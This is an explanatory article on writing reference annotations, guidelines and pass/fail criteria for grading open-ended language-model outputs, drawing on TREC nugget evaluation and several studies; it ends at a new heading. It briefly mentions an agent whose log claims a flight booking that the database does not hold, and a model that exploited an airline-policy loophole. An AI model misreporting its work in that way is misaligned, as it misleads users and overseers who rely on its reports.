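# Reference annotations and pass/fail criteria for grading open-ended model outputs

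## What it means to grade an output that has no single right answer

Reference annotation means writing down, before grading starts, what a language model's output should contain or satisfy. The result, also called a reference annotation, may be a one-word answer, a model essay, a list of facts or a set of pass/fail criteria. A grader, either a person or another language model, then compares each output with the annotation and decides how well the output did.

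How hard an output is to grade depends on the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a best-practice document from nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes question-answer pairs, which have a set answer, from open-ended evaluations, which have many possible correct responses. An open-ended output is a model's answer to a task of the second kind, where acceptable answers differ in content and not only in wording. Examples include research reports, advice, and the work log of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

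### Why one stored answer stops working

An evaluator can grade answers to "What is the capital of France?" by storing the word "Paris" and having a program compare each output with it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, uses a typical matcher. It converts the output to lower case, drops articles and extra spaces, and accepts the output if it equals a stored answer or one contains the other as whole words. "The capital is Paris" passes and "Lyon" fails. The method works because nearly every acceptable answer contains the same word and hardly any wrong answer does.

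The matcher just described still makes two kinds of mistakes. A false pass is a bad output that the grading rule accepts. For example, if "Edward Hopper" is stored as the right painter, the matcher gives credit to "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". A false fail is a good output that the rule rejects. *PoTRE* (2026) lists several under strict exact matching, including "7/5" where the stored answer was 1.4, and "Aspergillosis", a type of fungal infection, where it was "Fungal infection". Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call string matching brittle for this reason. An evaluator can fix most such cases by storing more spellings, as long as the acceptable answers are all versions of one answer.

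The prompt "Name three cities in Europe" has no single right answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to point out that two correct answers may share nothing. A list of 500 European cities yields more than 20 million acceptable trios. Nobody would store them all, so it makes more sense to store a rule that requires three different names, each on the list. The evaluator is then writing criteria instead of answers.

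Outputs can also be partly right. Asked for three European cities, one model names two, another names three and adds a true remark about where they lie, and a third names three plus a city outside Europe. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes and rank them. A correct answer with harmless extra detail ranks above an incomplete answer, which ranks above a correct answer with a falsehood added. They then tested whether common automatic scores follow this ranking. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with the stored answer, gave the better of two answers the higher score in 51.57% of pairs. ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, did so in 55.35%, where chance would give 50%. The test answers were built from school and university exam questions, so word overlap fails even on answers much shorter than a report.

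A report adds the choice of what to include at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends exact matching for "What was Company X's Q3 revenue?" but notes that experts may disagree on whether a research synthesis is comprehensive, and that the facts shift as the sources change. Agents can also surprise the people who wrote the test. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic judged the result better for the user. That makes it a false fail. (The airline might see it differently, and somebody has to decide whose view counts.)

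### The parts of a grading scheme

Any grading scheme has the same six parts, though some may be too small to notice. The task is what the evaluator asks of the model. The output is what the model produces. For an agent, the evaluator must specify which product counts, because in Anthropic's example a booking agent can end its log by saying it booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The reference annotation states what the output should contain or satisfy. Annotators, the people who write references or grade outputs, follow the guideline to stay consistent on questions such as whether "guns" counts as a mention of firearms. A verdict is the grader's decision on one criterion for one output. The final score comes from a rule for combining verdicts.

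A question with one right answer, such as the capital of France, needs only one criterion. The verdict on that criterion is also the final score, and the guideline is a few lines of code. For an open-ended output, the criteria, verdicts, final score and guideline are separate decisions, and any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right.

### One answer graded three ways

In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated systems that search a large document collection and write an answer from what they find. The organisers took 301 questions from Bing search logs and allowed 400 words per answer. One user had typed "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", referring to the route that carried European goods to Africa, enslaved people to the Americas, and sugar, coffee and tobacco back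 to Europe.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a study of how far a language model could take over the grading, includes a shortened sample answer that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. The full answer has thirteen sentences. It explains that African rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them for gold, guns and other goods to Europeans, who seldom left the coast and depended on intermediaries. It also mentions the growth of states such as Dahomey and the opposition of some rulers, and it repeats itself a good deal.

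**Against a model paragraph.** The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, a College of Charleston project, has a passage on almost exactly this question. According to the passage, Europeans relied on African rulers and traders to bring captives to the coast. Many of the captives came from military and political conflict. Europeans encouraged demand for their goods and formed military alliances to increase the supply of captives. African leaders negotiated their own terms and could refuse to sell when the loss of local labour outweighed the profit.

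A grader who compares the sample answer with this passage will find that the answer covers the intermediaries, the journey to the coast and the European goods, but omits the alliances and war as a source of captives. The grader cannot tell whether that is enough to pass, because the passage does not mark which points are essential. The answer also mentions Dahomey, which the passage does not, and a grader with nothing else to go on cannot tell whether this is a welcome addition or a mistake. If the reference were instead Slavery and Remembrance's *Capture and Captives*, which names Dahomey among the powerful slave-trading states of the eighteenth century, the mention would earn credit. Both pages are reasonable accounts of the history, and the grade depends on which one the evaluator happened to use.

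TREC graders check an answer against a list of single facts, called nuggets. For each nugget, a grader decides whether the answer contains it, yes or no, though in practice the 2024 graders could also say "partly". The people who make the list mark a nugget as vital if a good answer must contain it, or okay if it is worth having but not essential. Pradeep and colleagues show five facts from each of two lists for the triangle-trade question. A language model wrote one list and graded the answer against it. For the other, a NIST annotator edited a model's draft and graded the answer by hand.

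| List and grader | African rulers … | Importance | In the sample answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | yes |
| Model | waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| Model | exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| Model | were crucial to the scale of the trade | vital | yes |
| Model | caused more slavery within Africa | okay | partly |
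| Annotator | sold slaves to European traders | vital | yes |
| Annotator | sold war captives | okay | no |
| Annotator | sold criminals | okay | no |
| Annotator | sold debtors | okay | no |
| Annotator | did lasting harm to Africa | okay | no |

The answer fully covers two of the five facts on the model's list and one of the five on the annotator's, so it scores 40% on the first and 20% on the second. Giving half credit for partly covered facts raises the first score to 60% and leaves the second at 20%. If only vital facts count, the answer scores 50% on the model's list and 100% on the annotator's, which has only one vital fact. The same answer can therefore score from 20% to 100%, depending on the list and the scoring rule.

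The paper prints these samples of five facts as an illustration, so their scores are not the actual grades. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) give both lists in full, with fifteen and eighteen facts, in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. The answer covers 6 of the 15 facts on the first list (40%) and 5 of the 18 on the second (28%). It covers 4 of 9 vital facts on the first (44%) and 1 of 6 on the second (17%). The perfect score on vital facts was an accident of sampling. The gap between the full lists is real, but it could come from the facts listed or from the grader, since both changed. A few facts appear on both lists, which helps separate these causes. The model marked the fact that rulers took captives to coastal slave forts as covered, but the annotator did not; the answer mentions the coast but no forts. The annotator marked the fact about firearms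 as covered and the model marked it only "partly" covered, although the answer says "guns". Some verdicts are debatable. For example, the annotator found no statement that the trade increased the rulers' power, but the answer says European goods gave them military and political advantages over their rivals.

A narrow check is a pass/fail decision on a single claim or criterion. For example, the answer passes the criterion "the answer states that African rulers received firearms in exchange for captives" because it lists guns among the benefits. That verdict doesn't cover the other twelve sentences, and an answer that placed the whole trade in the wrong century would also pass. That pass would be correct for the criterion, and would be a false pass only if someone treated it as approval of the whole answer.

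A narrow check can also start from the output. The sample answer claims that Dahomey became one of the most prosperous nations through the slave trade. Slavery and Remembrance describes Dahomey as powerful and in control of inland slave routes, which nearly supports the claim. A strict grader with only that page as evidence would fail the claim.

### Recall and precision

The two directions of checking correspond to two standard measures. Recall is how much of what should be said the output says:

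recall = required facts that the output contains ÷ all required facts

Precision is how much of what the output says is right:

precision = correct claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output

An answer can easily score high on precision and low on recall, or the reverse. The single sentence "African rulers sold slaves to European traders" has perfect precision but a recall of 1 in 18 on the annotator's full list. An answer that stated all eighteen facts and then added eighteen invented ones would have perfect recall and a precision of one half.

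Scoring an answer against a list of required facts measures only recall, as Pradeep and colleagues say of their own scores. For example, the sample answer states that "many African rulers and merchants" opened new trade routes to get around rulers who refused to cooperate. One of the passages that the TREC search returned has nearly the same sentence, but it credits only merchants. Neither full list includes a fact about trade routes, so the doubtful claim does not lower the answer's score.

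TREC covers that side with a separate exercise that compares each sentence with the passage it cites. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), "weighted precision" is the share of citations that support their sentence, and "weighted recall" is the share of sentences that have such support. Both concern what the answer says, so even weighted recall is closer to precision in the sense above. They differ from that precision, though, because a sentence can match its source and still be false. Later editions kept the two exercises separate. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation for completeness and another for support. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), the 2026 rules reward nugget coverage and citation support, alongside head-to-head comparisons of answers.

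A reference paragraph can be used to measure both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the paragraph's points that appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the paragraph supports, but this figure is fair only if the paragraph contains every true thing a good answer might say. Otherwise, correct additions like Dahomey count as errors. A single narrow check measures neither quantity, but many checks of the form "is this fact present?" add up to recall, and many of the form "is this claim right?" add up to precision.

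### From one claim to a complete reference

Reference annotations range from narrow checks to rubrics, which combine several criteria for the same task, often with weights. The term "rubric" comes from educational testing and has no settled meaning. The International Network uses it for an ordered set of scoring levels, each with its own requirements. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any structured set of explicit criteria. The paper distinguishes holistic grading, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic grading, which scores each dimension of quality, and atomic grading, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. A rubric for pass/fail work is atomic in this sense.

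A yes-or-no criterion can accept different correct answers. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) consider a question about which traditional dishes use a given ingredient. Two answers that name different dishes can be equally good, so their rubric lists seven dishes and requires at least two of them. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the grade. They also write criteria for order, because a history that gives every step correctly but in the wrong sequence is still wrong.

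The complete reference is at the far end. Its writers intend it to contain everything a good answer should say, or every acceptable answer. "Paris" is a complete reference that takes no effort to write, and a longer list is not necessarily more complete. Completeness depends on what a grader may conclude when something is absent from the reference. A narrow check supports no conclusion about claims it does not name. If a reference holds everything a good answer should say, an answer can do without any fact outside it, and if it holds every acceptable answer, any other answer is wrong. The triangle-trade lists fall between the two ends because graders treat the vital facts as everything an answer must say, while the lists leave open what else it may say.

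## Writing the guideline that says what counts as correct

An annotation guideline keeps annotators consistent on points such as whether "guns" counts as firearms, on which the two graders of the triangle-trade answer differed. It must settle six matters: what unit the annotator judges; which wordings count as the same answer; how false statements affect the grade of an otherwise correct output; how to treat hedges, refusals, partial answers and false premises; what evidence the annotator may consult; and what to do with an item that nobody can decide. If the guideline leaves one of these open, each annotator decides it alone, and their grades later disagree.

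### The unit and the wording

A grader can judge the whole output, only its final answer, or each claim separately. The choice matters when an output is partly right and partly wrong. Judging the whole output at once is quick but harder than it looks. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who build products with language models graded outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The model's task was to identify the people, companies and other named entities in 100 tweets. Three of the nine found it difficult to keep all the criteria in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time.

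The next decision is which wordings count as the same answer. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this decision can affect results. The test has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, each with a passage to read and a reference answer written by a specialist. The questions ask for a rule, a calculation, or the order of events, or ask whether two passages contradict each other. Twelve models answered all of them.

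Pall's strict rule accepts an answer if it matches the reference apart from capitalization and punctuation, shares enough words with it, or contains exactly the same set of numbers. For the contradiction questions, the rule compares only the opening "yes" or "no". A model that shows its working writes more numbers than the reference contains, so the number test can reject a correct answer.

The strict rule also rejected equivalent answers written by a person. A second annotator answered 180 of the questions without seeing the references, and Pall scored those answers with the same rule. The two annotators agreed on 86.1% of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.712 on the contradiction questions. On the calculations, 36 of 44 answers (82%) matched. Pall checked the eight mismatches by hand and found that each pair of answers gave the same value or conclusion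 but differed in currency symbols, units, date formats or the steps shown. By that review, the annotators agreed on all 44 calculations.

Pall also kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the grading rule. One variant replaced the matcher with phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, allowing for rounding within 1%. The contradiction questions kept their yes-or-no match. Another variant accepted an answer if either the matcher or the judge did.

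| Rule | Range of scores | Highest-scoring model | Place of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 75.1–89.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12th |
| Judge's verdict | 87.2–94.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | tied 7th |
| Either one accepts | 94.1–98.0% | LLaMA-3.3-70B and DeepSeek, tied | tied 1st |

Gemini 2.5 Pro went from tenth place under strict matching to first under the judge, and only one of the twelve models ranked the same under both. The rank correlation was −0.27, which for twelve models is consistent with no relationship. The judge accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek answers that the matcher had rejected on the judged questions.

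Pall tested whether the difference arose because some models write longer answers, but length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept once the analysis controlled for task and model. Some of DeepSeek's poor showing may come from the test setup, because a rerun with equal limits on output length raised its strict score by 10.6 points, while ten other models moved by at most 4.2. The judge, phi4-mini, is not authoritative either. It agreed with another model on 80% of the 874 answers that both judged. The study therefore gives good evidence that the rule can reorder the models, but much weaker evidence about which order is right. The strict order is the useful one for some purposes, since a compliance program that reads answers in a fixed format would fail to process many of the answers that only the judge accepted.

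In this setup, the general instructions prohibited a preamble, while the instructions for calculations required the models to show their steps. Whoever writes the guideline should read it alongside the task prompt, because otherwise an output can lose marks for following the prompt.

### False extras, hedges and refusals

Suppose that the question is who painted *Nighthawks* and the output is "Edward Hopper, who painted it in Paris in 1925". The name is right, and the place and date are wrong (Hopper painted it in New York in 1942). Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, used a guideline under which this output passes. They were studying whether a model's confidence predicts the correctness of its short answers, and they needed human verdicts to compare it with. In paraphrase, the guideline has five rules:

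1. Decide whether the response is correct or incorrect, given the set of reference answers.
2. A correct response must contain at least one of the reference answers.
3. If the response gives no definite answer, for example because the model refuses or claims not to know, mark it incorrect.
4. If the response is nonsense, such as one string repeated over and over, mark it incorrect.
5. If the response contains the right answer and adds other claims, there is no need to check those claims. Mark it incorrect only if they are so irrational that they spoil the whole response.

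This narrow rule is good for its purpose, and an annotator can apply it in seconds without looking anything up. One author graded 100 responses for each of twelve combinations of model and question set, and the other graded two of those batches again. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

Under rules 2 and 5, a response can pass despite errors and omissions. It may include any number of ordinary false statements alongside the right name, since only absurd ones count against it. On an ambiguous question, one acceptable reading is enough, even if a helpful answer would have mentioned the others. A reader who sees "90% correct" under this guideline learns that 90% of the responses contained the expected answer, but almost nothing about the other sentences, which have to be checked separately with other methods.

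The rules don't make clear how to grade hedged answers. "Probably Edward Hopper, though it could be Norman Rockwell" contains the reference answer, and rule 3 covers only responses that give no definite answer. One annotator could pass the response for naming Hopper, and another could fail it for not choosing. A guideline can settle this with a line such as "accept a hedged answer if it clearly prefers the right one".

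Refusals are easy to grade consistently, but grading them fairly is hard because the right grade depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Rule 3 treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which makes sense when the aim is to count right answers. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, an evaluator may want a separate category for refusals, since "I don't know" is safer than a guess.

How to grade a partial answer depends on how the references relate to each other. If they are different names for one person, matching one is enough. If the question asks for three causes of a war and the references are those three causes, an answer that matches only one is a third complete, but it would still pass under rule 2.

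The guideline needs a separate rule for questions with false premises. If a model is asked what year Hopper won the Nobel Prize, it should reply that he never won one. But if the question writer made a mistake and the reference contains only a year, the annotator has to fail that reply under rule 2. The guideline should let annotators report the question instead of failing a correct reply.

Most evaluators in this field don't write such rules for people. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on model confidence and found that six used human labelling. Others applied a cut-off to a word-overlap score, and the cut-offs for ROUGE measures included 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A cut-off also serves as a guideline, but it comes without written reasoning that anyone could dispute. In their own study, Ilia and Aziz gave the two language models used as graders a shorter instruction than the human annotators received.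 It covered equivalence in meaning but not refusals, nonsense or added claims, so some of the disagreement between people and models may come from the difference in instructions.

### Evidence, and items that nobody can decide

An annotator may work from the reference alone, from a supplied document, or from anything on the web. This choice limits which errors annotators can catch and determines whether two annotators are looking at the same facts. Pall's second annotator had only the passage and the question, which makes a disagreement easier to trace than if each annotator had searched separately.

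The five-rule guideline also assumes that the reference answers the exact question being graded. That assumption is safe for trivia but fails for an assistant that answers questions about particular customers, as Chhabra, Patel and Medrano (2026) show in *CARGO*, a method for evaluating technical-support agents at Dell Technologies. An evaluator can store a reference answer for each kind of question but not for every support case, so the nearest reference is usually about another customer's case. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, a user asks for the status of case 171056262, and the assistant replies that it is "Pending Customer". The stored answer concerns case 215474133, which is closed. A model grader that compared the two answers literally gave the reply a correctness score of zero.

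Annotators who follow the CARGO guideline first decide whether the reference answers the same kind of question by the same kind of procedure, ignoring names, numbers and dates. If it does not, they give no score. Otherwise, they use the reference as a guide to the right procedure and rate the output from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and helpfulness. They also rate how free the output is from invented facts by checking its claims against the known facts of the live case. Only a claim that contradicts those facts lowers this rating, so a claim that cannot be checked against them does not. For each contradiction, the annotator must write down both the claim and the fact it contradicts.

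Chhabra and colleagues tested the scoring rules, without the opening question about fit, using a model grader and a set of answers that included planted errors. When the grader compared answers with references literally, it rejected all 50 correct answers whose references concerned another case, with or without the facts of the live case. Under CARGO's instructions, it rejected none of the 50 and caught all 50 planted contradictions. In a smaller control test, most of the improvement came from the definitions of the scores, which refer to the facts of the live case instead of the reference. But the grader caught only 10 of 50 procedural errors, such as a missing step or the wrong policy, because nothing in the facts of the case contradicted them.

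The annotation guideline covers this mistake with a worked example in which an answer changes "eligible" to "not eligible" without contradicting any known fact. Annotators must score that answer no higher than 2 for correctness. Two copies of a language model then applied the guideline to 40 items, and a third copy settled disagreements. They agreed with each other almost perfectly but caught only 3 of the 10 procedural errors. The trial with human experts has not happened yet, so it is not yet known whether people would read the worked example and apply it.

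The same method also rarely penalises details that the grader cannot check. This is fair to an assistant that can see more records than the annotator, but it often lets an assistant make things up without losing marks. "Pending Customer" got full marks although no fact available to the grader confirmed it. In the planted-error test, the grader penalised only 3 of 46 answers with invented details it could not check.

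Some items can't be decided, whatever the evidence. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of models that answer in Russian, includes a criterion for outputs so damaged, by endless repetition or a switch of language, that no one can assess them. Ilia and Aziz count such outputs as wrong. Pall removed about 1.3% of the initial questions after a second reading by a model found genuine disagreement over the answer. All three choices are defensible, but the first treats the output as broken, the second treats it as bad, and the third treats the question as bad. A guideline that offers only "pass" and "fail" merges these cases, so it is better to have an "undecided" mark and to publish how often annotators used it.

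### One standard or many views

So far the guideline has imposed one standard on every annotator. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. A social media company needs it to enforce a single content policy. The alternative is descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views and the evaluator records the spread. This is the right choice for a researcher who studies what different people find hateful.

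They illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used a detailed guideline to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the same question about criteria but only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (a version for many annotators) |
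|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their personal opinions. If a guideline says only "pass if the report is accurate and complete", annotators will probably apply their own standards. The experiment covered one set of posts and one topic, hate speech, which is unusually contested, so the effect may be smaller for plain factual questions.

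Agreement under a prescriptive guideline also doesn't make the standard a good one, since annotators can all apply the same bad rule. But a written rule gives outsiders something to read and object to. Writing a guideline takes a lot of work, and none covers every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. In descriptive annotation, when two annotators differ, the labels don't show whether they hold different views or one of them misread the text. A fair picture of a population's views may also take dozens or hundreds of people per item.

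Pass/fail grading is nearly always prescriptive, because a pass has to mean the same thing for every output. For the flight-booking agent, the guideline writer has to choose between the customer's view and the airline's before grading starts. Descriptive questions are better for measuring readers' reactions, such as whether a letter of condolence sounds kind, and their results should be reported as a percentage of readers. Not choosing between the two approaches leads to the problem Röttger and colleagues found in most existing datasets, where the labels were part rule and part opinion.

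Annotators may not follow the rule they are given. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the rule they applied with each label, so that a strange verdict can be traced to a bad rule or a misreading. This matters even more with model annotators. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions in a codebook for news reports about protests, so that the label "march" might have the definition of a rally. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the written definition in 11% of cases and the label's original meaning in 56%. Further training on labelled examples strengthened the original meanings and did not reliably make models follow the definitions. The study used small to medium-sized models, and stronger ones may follow definitions more closely. Still, it seems unwise to name a verdict with an everyday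 word that means something else. If the rule is "contains one reference answer", the label could be "contains the answer" rather than "correct".

### Why criteria change once people see outputs

The nine practitioners who graded the tweet outputs could not write all their criteria before seeing any outputs. They needed criteria in order to grade, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and pointed out that teachers do the same when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of homework. Theirs appears to be the first description of it for language-model outputs.

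Some participants added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not imagined. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs contained a stray common noun, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also differed on what "no hashtags" meant, which became clear only when they saw outputs. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to skip "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol.

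Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because the participants were adapting them to the behaviour of one model, and a new model will behave differently. They compare this to a court, which never finishes interpreting the law because new cases keep arriving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but suggests they may have been responding to the peculiarities of those particular outputs. Some of their earlier concerns came up less often once they had concrete text to look at.

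The two kinds of change deserve different treatment. A criterion added for an unforeseen error usually reflects something true about the task and would have belonged in the guideline from the start. Moving from "all" to "most" because the model often fails "all" looks more like lowering the standard. The change may still be right if a few common nouns do no harm to whoever uses the list, but that reason doesn't depend on how often the model errs. A fair test is whether the author could defend the new rule to someone who had never seen the outputs. The study had nine participants with a single session each, so it can show that drift happens but not how much of it lowers the standard.

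People's ratings also vary when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with the same idea included in both. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44, which could be chance. Individual ratings changed much more. Zhang, Wang and Chen estimate that one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The weight that the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and feasibility stayed roughly constant. The data look more like scatter than the movement in one direction that "drift" suggests. In a long annotation job, repeating an item is an easy way to notice that an annotator's standard has changed.

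### Piloting, revising and freezing

Since some of the criteria will come out of the outputs, the guideline's author should meet the outputs early and on purpose. One of the nine practitioners thought that the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A pilot does this with a small batch, preferably from several models of different quality so that the rules do not grow around one model's habits. At least two people grade the batch separately and note the rule behind each verdict. Wherever they differ, the author finds out whether someone misapplied a rule or the rule was missing. Only a missing or unclear rule calls for a change of text. (A disagreement that survives both repairs goes to adjudication.)

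*FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, checks that every explicit requirement in the task has a criterion, that every criterion has a definite scoring rule, and that the whole set gives different scores to an expert's work and a deliberately worsened version of it. Its developers rewrite or remove criteria on which graders agree poorly. Removing criteria requires care, because people often disagree about the qualities that matter most, such as whether an analysis is sound, and a rubric without them will reliably measure trivia. Both the guideline and the annotators need a trial. *Eye of Judgement* tested candidate annotators before the main annotation and kept only those who did well.

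After each revision of the guideline, someone has to regrade the earlier outputs. One participant in the tweet study twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Doing so keeps the labels uniform but preserves a rule the grader no longer believes in. Revising the rule and regrading the earlier outputs takes longer, but it applies one standard to the whole set.

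The author then tries the revised text on fresh outputs and, if no new kind of dispute appears, freezes it. This means giving the guideline a version number and leaving it unchanged while the graded comparison runs. Otherwise an evaluator could loosen a rule, perhaps without noticing, when doing so would help a favoured model. For their planned study with experts, Chhabra and colleagues also fixed the hypotheses, measures and data split before annotation, and stored a digital fingerprint of the record so that a later edit would be visible. If a serious gap appears after freezing, the author writes a new version and every output is regraded, including those from models that did well under the old one.

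### A guideline for one question

The following draft covers the triangle-trade question. Its evidence is the two historical accounts introduced earlier, the College of Charleston passage and Slavery and Remembrance's *Capture and Captives*.

**Question:** how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade. **Version:** draft 0.1.

1. **Unit.** Give one verdict on the whole answer. Ignore style and repetition.
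2. **Pass.** Pass the answer if it states that African rulers supplied captives to European traders and that the rulers received goods in return.
3. **Wording.** Accept any wording with the same meaning. "Guns", "cloth" and "European products" all count as goods. "Rulers traded with Europeans" does not count as supplying captives.
4. **False extras.** Fail the answer if it contradicts either account on who supplied the captives, who bought them or when. Note any other doubtful claim, but do not fail the answer for it.
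5. **Hedges, refusals and partial answers.** Accept "many historians think". Fail a refusal, and fail an answer that meets only half of rule 2.
6. **Premise.** Accept an answer that adds that some rulers refused to take part. Fail one that denies that any ruler did.
7. **Evidence.** Use only the two accounts. Do not search the web.
8. **Undecided.** If the rules do not settle the case, mark it "undecided", copy out the sentence that caused the trouble, and pass it to a second annotator.

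GPT-4o's thirteen-sentence answer passes because it describes rulers selling captives for gold, guns and other goods. Its claim that Dahomey became one of the most prosperous nations goes in the notes under rule 4. The one-line answer "African rulers sold slaves to European traders" is harder to grade. Selling implies payment, but the answer mentions no goods, so two annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it passes. Rule 3 needs another line to cover this case before anyone freezes this version.

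## Building a complete reference answer

The draft guideline for the triangle-trade question passes any answer that states two facts. To measure how much of a subject an answer covers, an evaluator needs a longer list of everything a good answer should say. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the 2003 pilot that set the pattern for building such a list. In that pilot, NIST assessors graded answers to questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?", which call for several facts of uneven importance.

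### From pooled answers to a list of facts

The pilot had 25 questions. Six research groups submitted eight runs, a run being one system's answers to all the questions. Each answer was a list of text fragments, with no limit on length. Two assessors judged every answer separately, and one of them had written the question along with a definition of one or two paragraphs. Each assessor built a list and applied it in four steps:

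1. Read the answers from all the systems, and the question writer's definition.
2. List the nuggets.
3. Mark the vital ones. (Later TREC evaluations called the others "okay".)
4. Go back through the answers and mark where each nugget appears, counting a repeated nugget once.

The assessor reads the pooled answers before writing the list, so nobody has to think of every fact alone. But the list then depends on which systems supplied the answers, and it will probably omit any fact that none of them found and the question writer did not know.

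Before listing any nuggets, the assessors gave each answer overall scores from 0 to 10 for content and organisation. Both assessors ranked system F first, system A second, and C and H in the last two places. Voorhees could then check whether the nugget scores agreed with these overall impressions.

### Turning the marks into a score

Recall is easy to compute from the marks, but precision is harder because it requires counting everything the answer says. In a trial before the pilot, assessors found it unworkable to list every concept in an answer. Voorhees gives the example of "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be one fact about an actor's latest job or separate facts about the film, the channel and the day. Recall can't be the only measure, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection.

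Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget in the answer, vital or not, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, and an answer loses precision only when it exceeds its total allowance:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets

allowance = 100 × all nuggets in the answer

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

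F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The F-score combines precision and recall, and β sets how much more recall counts. The pilot used β = 5, so the F-score is 26 × precision × recall ÷ (25 × precision + recall). Voorhees calls the value arbitrary, but it reflects the emphasis on content in the overall scores and the crudeness of the length measure.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The others were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography, and his activism on human embryo research. One system's answer mentions the acting, the riding accident, and his role as a spokesman, but not the treatment. It has two of the three vital nuggets and one other, so recall is 2/3 and the allowance is 300 characters. If the answer were 400 characters long,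 precision would be 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, and F would be 13 ÷ 19.42, or about 0.67.

The answer printed in the paper is shorter, at about 170 characters, so its precision is 1. The following table shows what happens if the system pads the answer without adding any nuggets.

| Length in characters | Precision | F with β = 5 | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
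| 400 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With β = 5, an answer nearly six times as long loses only 0.04. TREC lowered β to 3 in 2004 because the original value favoured recall too heavily, as Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) explain in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*.

This "precision" also measures brevity rather than truth, because it depends on length. The short Reeve answer has about 130 characters of its allowance left, enough room for an invented fact or two without a penalty. Once the allowance is used up, adding a true fact that is missing from the list lowers the score as much as adding a false one.

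The pilot's rankings were still stable. The eight systems ranked in the same order under both assessors' nugget scores, except that D and G, which were within 0.01 of each other on both lists, swapped places. The scores varied more, with the best system getting 0.688 on one list and 0.757 on the other. But eight systems of very different quality are fairly easy to rank. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that at full scale, with 50 questions, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better. Relatively few of the runs submitted in 2003 differed by that much.

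### Deciding which facts are vital

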